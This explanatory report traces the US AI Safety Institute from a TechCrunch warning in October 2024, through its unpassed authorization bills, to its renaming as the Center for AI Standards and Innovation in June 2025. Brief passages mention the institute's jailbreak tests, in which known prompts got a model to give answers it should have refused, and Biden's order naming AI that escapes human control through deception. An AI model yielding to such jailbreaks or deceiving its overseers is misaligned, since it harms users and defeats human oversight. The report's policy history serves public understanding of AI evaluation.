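# TechCrunch's October 2024 warning about the US AI Safety Institute, and what happened to the institute

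## The institute in October 2024 and what TechCrunch warned

The US AI Safety Institute was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies that build them. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The office had this name from November 2023 until June 2025. On 22 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, the technology news site TechCrunch published *The US AI Safety Institute stands on shaky ground*, in which the journalist Kyle Wiggers reported that the office could disappear. Congress had passed no law establishing it, its budget was about $10 million, and a new president could repeal the executive order behind it. Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate, had promised to repeal the order.

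### What the institute did

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out his administration's policy on AI, on 30 October 2023. A president can issue an executive order to federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can withdraw it the same way. The Commerce Department announced the institute that week in a press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The institute would "support the responsibilities" that the order gave the department. It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers.

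Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, came from the White House, where she had worked on economic policy. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced her appointment, Biden's economic adviser Lael Brainard called her a key contributor to the design of the order. Kelly set out her plans in July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the conversation as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She wanted testing, guidance and research to inform one another because so many questions about how the models work were still open. This mix was unusual for a government office. Her head of safety was Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its behavior. A consortium of about 280 companies, universities and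 other organizations advised the staff. A few days before the conversation, the institute had published draft guidance on preventing the deliberate misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and opened it to public comment for 45 days.

No company had to follow any of this. Kelly said the institute was "not a regulatory organization." Biden's order did place one requirement on AI developers, which was to tell the government about models trained with around 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times the scale of most models then on the market, and about the safety tests they ran on them. But that power came from the Defense Production Act and belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had not yet finished the rules in July 2024. The institute had to rely on persuasion. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen,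 suggested that a bank's chief technology officer, for example, could take the guidance to Google or Microsoft and ask whether the company followed it, and Kelly agreed.

The institute's access to AI models depended on the same goodwill. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute would work with the companies on how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and would suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. When Wiggers wrote about the institute eight weeks later, it had staff, a program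 and two leading AI developers as partners, but almost nothing about it was compulsory.

### An office without a statute

Wiggers was right that no statute established the institute. The consequences are less clear, because Congress ordinarily authorizes and funds a federal program in separate laws. James Saturno of the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, explains the difference in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2023). An authorization defines what the government may do. It can establish an agency or program, give it duties and set a ceiling on its funding, but it provides no money. An appropriation provides the money, usually for a single federal fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September.

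House rules have required since 1837 that an authorization come before an appropriation, and Senate rules have required this, in a looser form, since 1850. These rules govern debate, and the Constitution has no such requirement. A House member who objects to an unauthorized item in a spending bill has to raise a point of order, and the House can waive the rule in advance. Once the bill becomes law, the objection no longer applies. Saturno quotes the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, as saying that the enacted appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization."

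An office inside an existing agency is even easier to fund, because the House accepts a broad grant of authority and does not require a spending item to match a specific line in an earlier law. Congress founded NIST, as the National Bureau of Standards, to do measurement and standards work, which arguably includes testing AI models. Under House precedents, an executive order does not count as authorization unless it derives from a statute. The institute's funding therefore more likely rested on NIST's own legal powers and the yearly spending laws than on any executive order Biden signed.

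Congress also often funds work that lacks a current authorization. In *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that Congress had appropriated $516 billion that year for activities whose authorizations had expired. CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* for 2026 put the figure at $494 billion, across 512 expired authorizations. The comparison is loose, because Congress had at some point voted for each of those programs but had never voted to create the institute. Even so, the lack of a statute did not mean there was no lawful way to fund the institute.

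The institute lacked statutory protection. Duties that a statute gives an agency survive a change of president and, according to Saturno, even a year in which Congress fails to provide enough money for them. Only another law can remove them. A department that sets up an office by announcement can presumably rename, shrink or close it in much the same way. Bills then pending in both chambers would have given the institute statutory protection.

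Wiggers also reported a financial argument for such a law from Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that was lobbying for authorization. MacKenzie told him that the members who write spending bills tend to favor bodies that Congress has formally authorized, since these have broad support and look permanent, whereas an unauthorized office can look like one administration's project. This is plausible, but it is a lobbyist's account and came without figures. The CBO totals show that Congress funds programs without a current authorization, but not whether it would give them more money with one. Even when a program is authorized, Congress can fund it at a lower level than the law allows, or not at all, and any amount named in the law can serve as a cap.

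### About $10 million

The budget figure was Wiggers's own, and the public record supports it, except that $10 million was the most the institute could get. The number dates to 5 January 2024, when four senators asked the Senate's appropriators for $10 million to set the institute up. Senator Todd Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024) lists them as Republicans Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell. The spending legislation for fiscal 2024 included "up to $10 million." Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called it a strong down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*.

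NIST had to find the institute's $10 million within its research budget, which Congress had cut from $890 million to $857 million. Christopher Szakal, who ran NIST's program office, showed this to the agency's advisers in June 2024, in slides titled *NIST Budget Update* (2024). The rest of NIST's research had about $847 million, nearly 5 percent less than the year before. NIST's total budget fell by a little over 10 percent, but more than half of that drop was money that NIST passes on to local projects.

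NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told members of Congress in May 2024 that budget cuts at NIST had led to a hiring freeze and the departure of students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on electric vehicle, clinical and biological standards. She said the agency was meeting its deadlines under Biden's order, but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute (Axios, 2024). Taking its budget from other NIST laboratories presumably also made the institute an easy target for future cuts, though nobody quoted in the article said so.

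The administration had asked for a good deal more. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) contains a request for an extra $47.7 million for AI, which would have raised that line from $35.0 million to $82.7 million and its staff from 28 positions to 72. It is tempting to set the $47.7 million beside the $10 million and conclude that Biden wanted to multiply the institute's budget nearly fivefold. The request does not support that. It covered the institute and NIST's wider AI research together, and NIST did not split the sum between them. (A larger figure, $65 million, also circulated; as FedScoop explained, that was for AI work across the whole Commerce Department.)

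The 44 new posts included 14 computer scientists and ten social scientists. The highest salary among them was about $164,000, far less than private companies in the field pay. With the increase, NIST expected to use new testing facilities to evaluate three AI benchmarks in 2025, rising to 12 a year by 2029, but without it NIST expected to evaluate none in any year.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted this money approved. It is the first signer listed on an April 2024 letter, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), that urged senators to grant the full $47.7 million. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen also signed, so the appeal had support well beyond the groups that worry most about AI. The appeal failed. The increase had not come when Wiggers's article appeared, three weeks into fiscal 2025, and in March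 2025 Congress extended the 2024 funding arrangements to the end of September, according to a coalition letter from Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer advocacy group.

### Repeal of the order

The article's most dramatic claim was that a president who repealed Biden's order would thereby dismantle the institute. MacKenzie, who made this prediction, used it to argue for the law his group wanted, saying that if Congress authorized the institute, it would survive no matter who won the election. He could still be right, but his interest in the law is a reason to examine the two steps of the prediction separately.

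Trump had said he would repeal the order if he won, so repeal was a safe bet. It was much less certain that the institute would then close. The order was certainly the source of much of the institute's work. Kelly told her audience in July about guidance that the order's deadlines required, and NIST justified its request for more money by citing the sections of the order that it had to carry out. Repeal would take away those assignments and, just as important, the White House's backing. It would not automatically abolish an office that the Commerce Department had set up within NIST and that NIST paid for from its research budget. Trump repealed the order in January 2025, but this "did not undo Biden's creation" of the institute, as Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. The better version of MacKenzie's warning is that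 a hostile administration could close the institute at any time, with or without the order, because no law prevented it.

### What there was to lose

Wiggers conceded that the institute was a weak enforcer and that its standards were voluntary. He reported that think tanks and technology companies still valued it as the most promising route to benchmarks that later policy could build on. In October 2024, when the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were less than two months old, there was little evidence for or against this prediction.

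He also reported that interest groups feared the United States would cede leadership in AI to other countries if it let the institute fold. Several governments had founded similar bodies, and ten countries and the European Union had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of them. Raimondo announced American plans for the network at the same time, including a meeting in the San Francisco area (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). Allen put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million, more than six times the American institute's.

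Allen's conversation with Kelly gives a more definite meaning to losing "leadership." The European Union's AI Office has its own safety unit and also enforces a binding AI law. Allen described a case in which Europe requires a safety score of ten and the United States accepts five. American companies can live with that difference if both governments measure safety the same way. Otherwise, every company needs separate compliance staff and technical work for each market. Kelly agreed that common measurement was one of the outcomes she wanted from the network. Without an institute, the American government would have had less say in how the other members defined the scale.

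## Why Congress did not put the institute into law in 2024

When Wiggers's article appeared, a committee in each chamber of Congress had already approved a bill to put the institute into law. Both bills had sponsors from both parties and the support of the leading AI companies, but neither got a vote of the full House or Senate. The best-documented reason is that a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, kept the Senate bill out of the large year-end bills through which it could have become law. It is less clear why the House did not pass its own version.

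### The two bills

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) on 18 April 2024, with Todd Young as her main Republican partner. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists eight cosponsors, including four Republicans and the Democrat Chuck Schumer. The committee pulled the bill from the agenda of a meeting in May, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). It approved an amended version on 31 July by voice vote, so individual senators' votes were not recorded (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

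Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House's task force on AI. On 9 September they introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) with Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee. The committee approved the bill two days later, also by voice vote, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*.

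| | Senate bill, as amended in committee | House bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Main duties | Assess AI systems; develop voluntary best practices, testing methods and tools for detecting AI-generated content; work with allied governments | Evaluate AI capabilities and limitations; do measurement research for voluntary standards; assess economic and national security risks |
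| Money authorized for it | No sum named | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Experts NIST could hire outside the normal process | 30, until the end of 2035 | 15, until 2029 |
| Expiry | None for the institute itself | Six years after enactment |
| Information from companies | Exempt from public-records requests if the company calls it confidential | No agency at any level of government could use it to regulate the company that supplied it |

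Neither bill would have made testing compulsory. Under the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, the institute would have assessed AI systems using public information or what companies chose to provide, and NIST's director would have gained no enforcement power. The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* had a similar limit and also ruled out any duty to share data. The Congressional Budget Office's *Legislation Ordered Reported by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2024) lists no mandates in the Senate bill.

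The bills would have given the institute statutory protection but little more money. The House bill's $10 million was the same amount that Congress had allowed NIST to spend on the institute in 2024. The Senate bill offered stronger protection because it ordered NIST to establish the institute within 90 days. The House bill made the center depend on available appropriations and listed activities that its work "may include," so a hostile administration could have complied with it while doing very little.

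The Senate bill had become weaker in committee. Cantwell's April text gave the institute a director who reported directly to the head of NIST, and required it to regularly evaluate AI capabilities. The committee's version dropped both provisions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared the two bills in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). It worried that verbs such as "supporting" and "coordinating" would leave the institute writing standards for tests when it should be running tests itself.

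The nonprofit most sharply criticized the House bill's limit on using company information. Even if a company's data revealed an urgent danger, no federal or state agency could have used those data to regulate that company. The nonprofit also called $10 million insufficient and 30 staff "extremely restrictive," but it misread the staffing limits. The figures of 15 and 30 apply to specialists whom NIST may hire outside the normal process, not to the institute's whole staff.

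Cantwell's bill also had several provisions unrelated to the institute. It set up a testing program with the Department of Energy's laboratories, allowed prize competitions on subjects such as fentanyl detection, and ordered a study of federal rules that hold back AI. These provisions probably helped win Republican support. In the committee's announcement of the vote, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn praised the study and the role of Oak Ridge, the national laboratory in her state, but did not mention the institute.

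### The coalition letter

On the day TechCrunch published its article, MacKenzie's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), released a letter dated 21 October (ITI and ARI, 2024). Its 66 signers asked the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers of Congress to agree on a single bill and enact it before the Congress ended in early January 2025. They wanted the law to give the institute resources as well as legal standing, and they wanted the institute to test models before release.

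Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the letter. So did chipmakers, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, several universities, and groups that campaign for stricter AI rules, such as Encode Justice and the Center for AI Policy. Nvidia, Apple and Elon Musk's xAI are not on the list of signers. The same two organizers had sent a similar letter with more than 45 signers in July, two days before the Senate committee's vote (Gastfriend 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*).

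The companies that lobbied to make the institute permanent were lobbying for a body that would examine them, and their stated reasons were certainty and influence. Jason Oxman, who ran the trade association, said in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* that a permanent institute would keep the United States from falling behind other governments. The letter's signers warned against "letting other countries write the rules." In July they had also argued that a statute would guarantee companies of all sizes a voice in the standards, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024).

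A simpler explanation, suggested by the bills' terms, is that the institute would have placed few burdens on companies. Companies could have declined a test. The Senate bill would have kept their secrets out of public records, and the House bill would have barred anyone from regulating them based on information they provided.

AI companies could also gain from a good test result. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) points to NIST's tests of facial recognition, which began in 2017. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, NIST ranks them by accuracy, and buyers use the rankings to choose products. An AI company trying to sell to banks or hospitals could use a similar government test, and would presumably prefer one that would continue after an election.

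### Cruz's objections

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, saw the companies' enthusiasm as the best reason to oppose the bill. In his opening statement on 31 July, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that large companies first advertise their products as uniquely dangerous, then place former employees in government to write the rules, and finally applaud the result. He called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry comes to control the body that oversees it. He considered the existential dangers "all theoretical" and thought broad rules would protect large incumbents from competition and drive innovation to China. He preferred narrow laws against specific harms, such as his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on fake explicit images of real people.

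His description of the day's bills as first steps toward "heavy-handed AI regulation" does not fit the institute's part of S. 4178, which regulated nobody. He could have replied that voluntary guidance sometimes becomes mandatory in practice. Kelly had agreed in July that a bank might ask its AI supplier whether it followed the institute's guidance, and answering could be expensive for a small developer.

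The capture argument deserves more weight. The bill required NIST to consult a consortium that included AI companies at least once a quarter, and it created a foundation that could take private donations to support NIST's work. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted much stronger oversight than Cruz did, also warned that such donations could give companies undue influence. But Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, and EleutherAI, a small nonprofit that builds them, signed the letter asking for the institute. A scheme to shut out small and open developers would probably have hurt both.

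Cruz filed dozens of amendments before the committee met, according to Axios (2024). One, which had no cosponsors, would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on regulations based on Biden's AI order, the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, or similar documents. FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI* reports that the committee voted down a Cruz amendment to eliminate Biden's order. This was probably the same amendment.

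Two of his other amendments succeeded, and both were still in the text that Cantwell sent to the full Senate in December. The one on diversity programs would have required the president to ban federal agencies, within seven days, from promoting any of 13 ideas. Nine were general statements about race and sex, such as the claim that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. The other four concerned AI and data. The ban would have stopped agencies from encouraging developers to design systems that avoid unequal effects on protected groups, to adjust their data for that purpose, or to assess those effects before release. It would also have stopped agencies from promoting reviews of developers' data for what the agencies defined as bias or misinformation.

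This ban would have applied across the government, but it would have particularly affected NIST, whose framework for managing AI risk lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed," among the qualities of trustworthy AI. The institute would have been established in law but barred from working on part of its subject.

The second amendment addressed regulatory capture. It would have required fellows, consultants and contractors who worked on AI for an agency under the act, but were not federal employees, to certify that they would not perform work reserved for government officials. Inspectors general would have reported each year on who was paying these workers. Cruz continued to oppose the bill after winning these concessions.

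### From the election to the end of the Congress

In the summer, DLA Piper had warned that the Senate would have little time for separate votes on AI bills, and that some of their provisions might be added to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so members try to attach other legislation to it.

The election on 5 November made a deal less attractive to Republicans, who had won the presidency and the Senate and were about to keep the House. Axios (2024) counted 24 legislative days left in the year and noted that Republicans had little reason to bargain with Democrats when they could wait a few weeks and control both Congress and the presidency. Obernolte still told the news site NOTUS that he was "very optimistic" about a bill to make the institute permanent, and NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* named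 the defense bill as one possible route. In *The Lame Duck Dozen*, MacKenzie put the two institute bills at the top of a list of 12 that Congress could still pass.

Schumer and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, were meanwhile negotiating a package of AI bills. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig thought the package could include the institute, according to ID Tech's *Lame Duck Session of Congress Could Prove Consequential for AI, Biometrics Sectors*. Lawmakers released the final defense bill on 7 December without the package. Axios (2024) reported only that the deal "didn't materialize." The bill's remaining AI provisions required defense agencies to start pilot programs and similar projects (Mintz, 2024).

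Axios (2024) gave the clearest explanation five days later. It reported that lawmakers had hoped to put several AI measures, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, into must-pass legislation, but that a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, had prevented it. Cruz saw such bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans more directly, saying that he and Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year and that Senate Republicans walked away after the election.

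Cruz had found no support in committee for his moratorium, but his senior position there probably gave him influence in December. By custom, the negotiators add an outside bill to the defense bill only if the senior members of both parties on the responsible committees consent. Cruz was one of those members and was about to become the committee's chairman. Nothing public shows that he formally refused consent, but a refusal is the most likely way a handful of senators could have stopped a bill that had passed committee without a recorded vote.

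Congress's last chance to put the institute into law in 2024 was the year-end spending bill. Axios (2024) reported on 18 December that the version leaders released in mid-December left out the AI regulation bills that sponsors had fought for. The report did not name the institute's bill among them, so there is less evidence that anyone pushed to include it in the spending bill than in the defense bill. Trump and Musk then attacked that version as too long, and the shorter law that Congress passed on 21 December did not include the institute either.

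Cantwell reported S. 4178 to the full Senate on 18 December, the day Congress finished the defense bill, just as the chances of passing the legislation ran out. The Congressional Budget Office sent its cost estimate for the House bill the same day (*H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*).

Cruz's opposition does not explain why the House never voted on H.R. 9497. Republicans controlled the House, their committee chairman had cosponsored the bill, and there is no record of organized opposition to it there. The House could have passed it in September or December whatever the Senate intended. House leaders gave no public reason for not holding a vote. They may have seen no point in voting on a bill that would stall in the Senate, or they may have preferred to wait for Trump.

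Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so both bills lapsed on 3 January 2025. Young had said he would reintroduce his the following year, and in February 2025 Obernolte promised a new bill. Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill in February 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026)), and Obernolte's new bill cleared the House Science Committee that June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

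## From the repeal of Biden's order to the new name, January to June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The institute stayed open, although MacKenzie had predicted that a repeal would close it. Over the next few weeks, it lost its director and its role in American AI diplomacy, and seemed about to lose most of its staff. In June the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new list of duties.

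### Why the institute outlived the order

Biden's order did not itself create the institute, which the Commerce Department had chosen to set up to carry out work the order assigned. The order's section on safety standards, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST, and did not mention an AI safety institute. Elsewhere, the order explicitly directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board, and the health secretary to set up an AI task force.

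NIST had broad legal authority for the institute's work. Under section 272 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, may "take all actions necessary and appropriate" to carry out NIST's purposes, including developing methods for testing systems, working with industry and foreign governments on voluntary standards, and signing cooperative research agreements.

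Another section of the U.S. Code, 278h-1, deals with AI directly. Congress added it in January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. It requires NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI and allows it to support research on the "safety and robustness" of AI systems. Since 2022 it has also allowed NIST to set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail or come under attack. A president cannot repeal these provisions, and almost everything the institute did in 2024, including its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, fits under one of them.

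Nor did the money depend on the order, because it came from Congress's yearly spending laws.

Section 278h-1 is also relevant to MacKenzie's argument that formal authorization brings in money. It authorized $85.2 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2024 and $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. But the AI line in NIST's budget was $35.0 million when the agency asked for more. The authorized and budgeted amounts may not cover exactly the same activities, but the gap is large enough to suggest that authorization alone does little to increase a budget.

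The institute did lose something through the repeal, but there was little unfinished work to cancel, because most of NIST's safety tasks under the order had a 270-day deadline that ran out in July 2024. By September, NIST (2024) had published its guidance on secure software for generative AI, and the institute had released its draft on misuse. A second draft followed on 15 January 2025, and the public could comment on it until 15 March, well after the repeal.

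The bigger loss was the link between the institute's guidance and a legal duty. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report the results of safety tests "based on guidance developed by NIST." Companies could still have ignored the guidance when building their models, but not when reporting on them. The link was still mostly a prospect in July 2024, when the reporting rules were unfinished, and the repeal left the guidance purely voluntary.

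Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a second order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence." (Brookings says this order also repealed Biden's, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* gives the correct sequence.) The new order began a 180-day review of all actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order. Officials were to suspend, revise or rescind any that they considered a barrier to American dominance in AI.

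The review was a more direct threat to the institute than the repeal. Lawyers could have argued about whether the institute was such an action. Biden's order had not asked for it, but the U.S. Department of Commerce had announced it "at the direction of President Biden" and to support the department's duties under the order. An administration that wanted to close the institute could easily have used the review to do so.

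### Departures and threatened dismissals

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates industry standards. Kelly announced her departure in early February, which was unsurprising because she had helped design the order that Trump had just revoked. The institute was barely a year old, and as Meyer noted, neither it nor NIST now had a permanent head.

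The institute's staff were also missing from the American delegation to the AI Action Summit in Paris that month. The United States had launched the international network of safety institutes at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the United States refused to sign the closing declaration. Britain did not sign either. Days later it renamed its own safety institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation.

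On 19 February, Axios reported that NIST employees expected 497 people to be dismissed, about one in seven of the agency's roughly 3,400 staff. Bloomberg reported similar cuts. The expected cuts included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff who ran the government's semiconductor subsidies. Axios's sources thought the cuts would gut the institute, and Meyer wrote the next day that it seemed "effectively done for."

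The dismissals threatened the institute because its staff were new. Career civil servants serve a probationary period, typically a year, in which the government can dismiss them much more easily than other employees. The period can start again when someone moves to another agency or, in some cases, becomes a manager. On Trump's first day, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing people on probation. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, around March 2025, that the memo was a disruption for most agencies, but that "virtually all" of the institute's staff were on probation.

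The law MacKenzie's group wanted probably would not have prevented this. A statute can require NIST to have an institute without protecting its staff. The semiconductor program had a statute, the CHIPS Act of 2022, but its staff were on the same reported list.

Ball wrote that the threatened mass dismissal of the institute's staff "did not come to fruition," and that the personnel office had since added a paragraph to its memo saying it was not directing agencies to fire anyone. The figure of 497 was therefore a forecast by worried employees, and citing it as the number of people NIST fired is a mistake. But Ball was writing only about the institute, and other parts of NIST may have fared worse.

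It is not clear who or what saved the institute. Ball thought the damage to newer priorities such as AI was an unintended effect of general cost-cutting, which would make a correction easier. The institute's defenders also chose arguments that might appeal to the administration. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China," and Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the savings would be trivial. Howard Lutnick, who became Commerce Secretary that week, had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing. He had also said he wanted "light-touch" American standards that the rest of the world would follow.

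Ball, who had criticized Biden's approach to AI safety as hopelessly broad, made the most detailed conservative case for keeping the institute. He wrote that many people in Washington believed it existed to make AI "woke" or to censor it, but that he knew of no institute publication that fit this description. Its staff mostly worried about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and the work on bias and misinformation came from other parts of NIST. He wanted Congress to increase the institute's funding.

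Some of the institute's supporters already saw the word "safety" as a liability. Brookings, which also wanted to keep the institute, called the name "safety institute" a misnomer because it suggested "science fantasy fears" of AI escaping human control. It thought the new British name better described the work.

In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised research agreement to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. In the new version, NIST removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." It also removed work on authenticating and labeling AI-generated content.

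### The June reorganization

Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the 180-day review was due to end, in a press release titled *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). The department had also created the institute with a press release. Because no law defined the institute's duties, Lutnick could replace them without asking Congress. He left the office within NIST, which told its outside advisers that month that the center would continue to operate there (NIST, 2025).

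In the statement, Lutnick complained that people had used "the guise of national security" to justify censorship and regulation. He said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," and in the next sentence promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards." Paulo Carvao of Harvard's Kennedy School called this "somewhat contradictory" (Carvao (2025)). The complaint was also odd because the institute's standards were voluntary and could not have limited anyone.

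The list of duties that followed is more informative. The table compares the center's duties with the institute's May 2024 strategy, the founding announcement and the institute's work up to January 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce summarized the strategy in two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The strategy's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the organizations working on AI safety.

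| Subject | The institute | The center, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with AI companies | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Tests of models | Biological and cyber capabilities, software and AI development, safeguards | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Kept, with a narrower focus |
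| Guidance | Voluntary guidelines on safety, including misuse | Voluntary guidelines and standards, mainly on security | Kept, with a new emphasis |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed | Dropped |
| Outside researchers | Test environments for them | Not listed | Dropped |
| Foreign AI systems | No stated role | Assess adversaries' systems, including backdoors and foreign influence, and the spread of foreign AI | Added |
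| Foreign governments | Work with allied institutes on common methods | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; ensure American dominance of standards | Largely reversed |
| Other federal agencies | Task force on testing AI for national security risks, with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Joint work on evaluations with the same kinds of agencies | Kept |

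The institute's testing work changed least. In November 2024 the institute had published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had tested before release. The institute compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The new model had improved in biology, cyber tasks, and software and AI development. The testers also tried publicly known "jailbreaks," which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and got answers the model should have refused to give. In December the institute published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1, without the safeguards test, and found it stronger than the comparison models in some areas and weaker in others. The center could have done most of this work under its new duties.

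Biden's order had defined the models of greatest concern by their ability to do serious harm, and it gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Lutnick's list covered most of the first and all of the second but omitted the third. The words "such as" left the center free to study loss of control, but the word "demonstrable" probably discouraged it, since skeptics such as Cruz considered that kind of danger entirely theoretical.

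The center was to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. For American systems, the statement mentioned only the general task of identifying "vulnerabilities and threats." The word "safety" appeared only in the institute's old name.

The center's foreign role changed the most. Kelly had wanted the network of institutes to agree on how to measure safety, but Lutnick asked the center to represent American interests against other governments' AI rules. That task was closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement, and unusual for an office whose credibility abroad depended on its technical neutrality.

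### Continuity or a turn away from safety

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the announcement. In MacKenzie's press release, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson described it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and pointed to the center's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and the risks of domestic and foreign models. The group added that NIST's work on advanced AI had begun under the first Trump administration and that the president's new budget proposed to maintain funding for AI research. It had lobbied for the institute for more than a year and still wanted a statute and more money, so it had good reason to stress continuity and avoid a quarrel with Lutnick.

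Carvao came to the opposite conclusion. In July, he called the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities," away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) similarly described a pivot "toward national security and deregulation." Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) took a middle position, reporting that the center would pay more attention to the commercial potential of AI while still evaluating the safety of AI systems.

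Carson's reading fits the center's daily work better. The institute's core work was its voluntary agreements and its tests for cyber and biological risks, and both lasted under the center. NIST later renegotiated the earlier agreements with companies, according to ExecutiveGov's May 2026 report *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Carvao also gave the institute too much credit for public accountability, since it could not compel a company to do anything. "Deregulation" is a strange word for the changes because the institute had never regulated companies.

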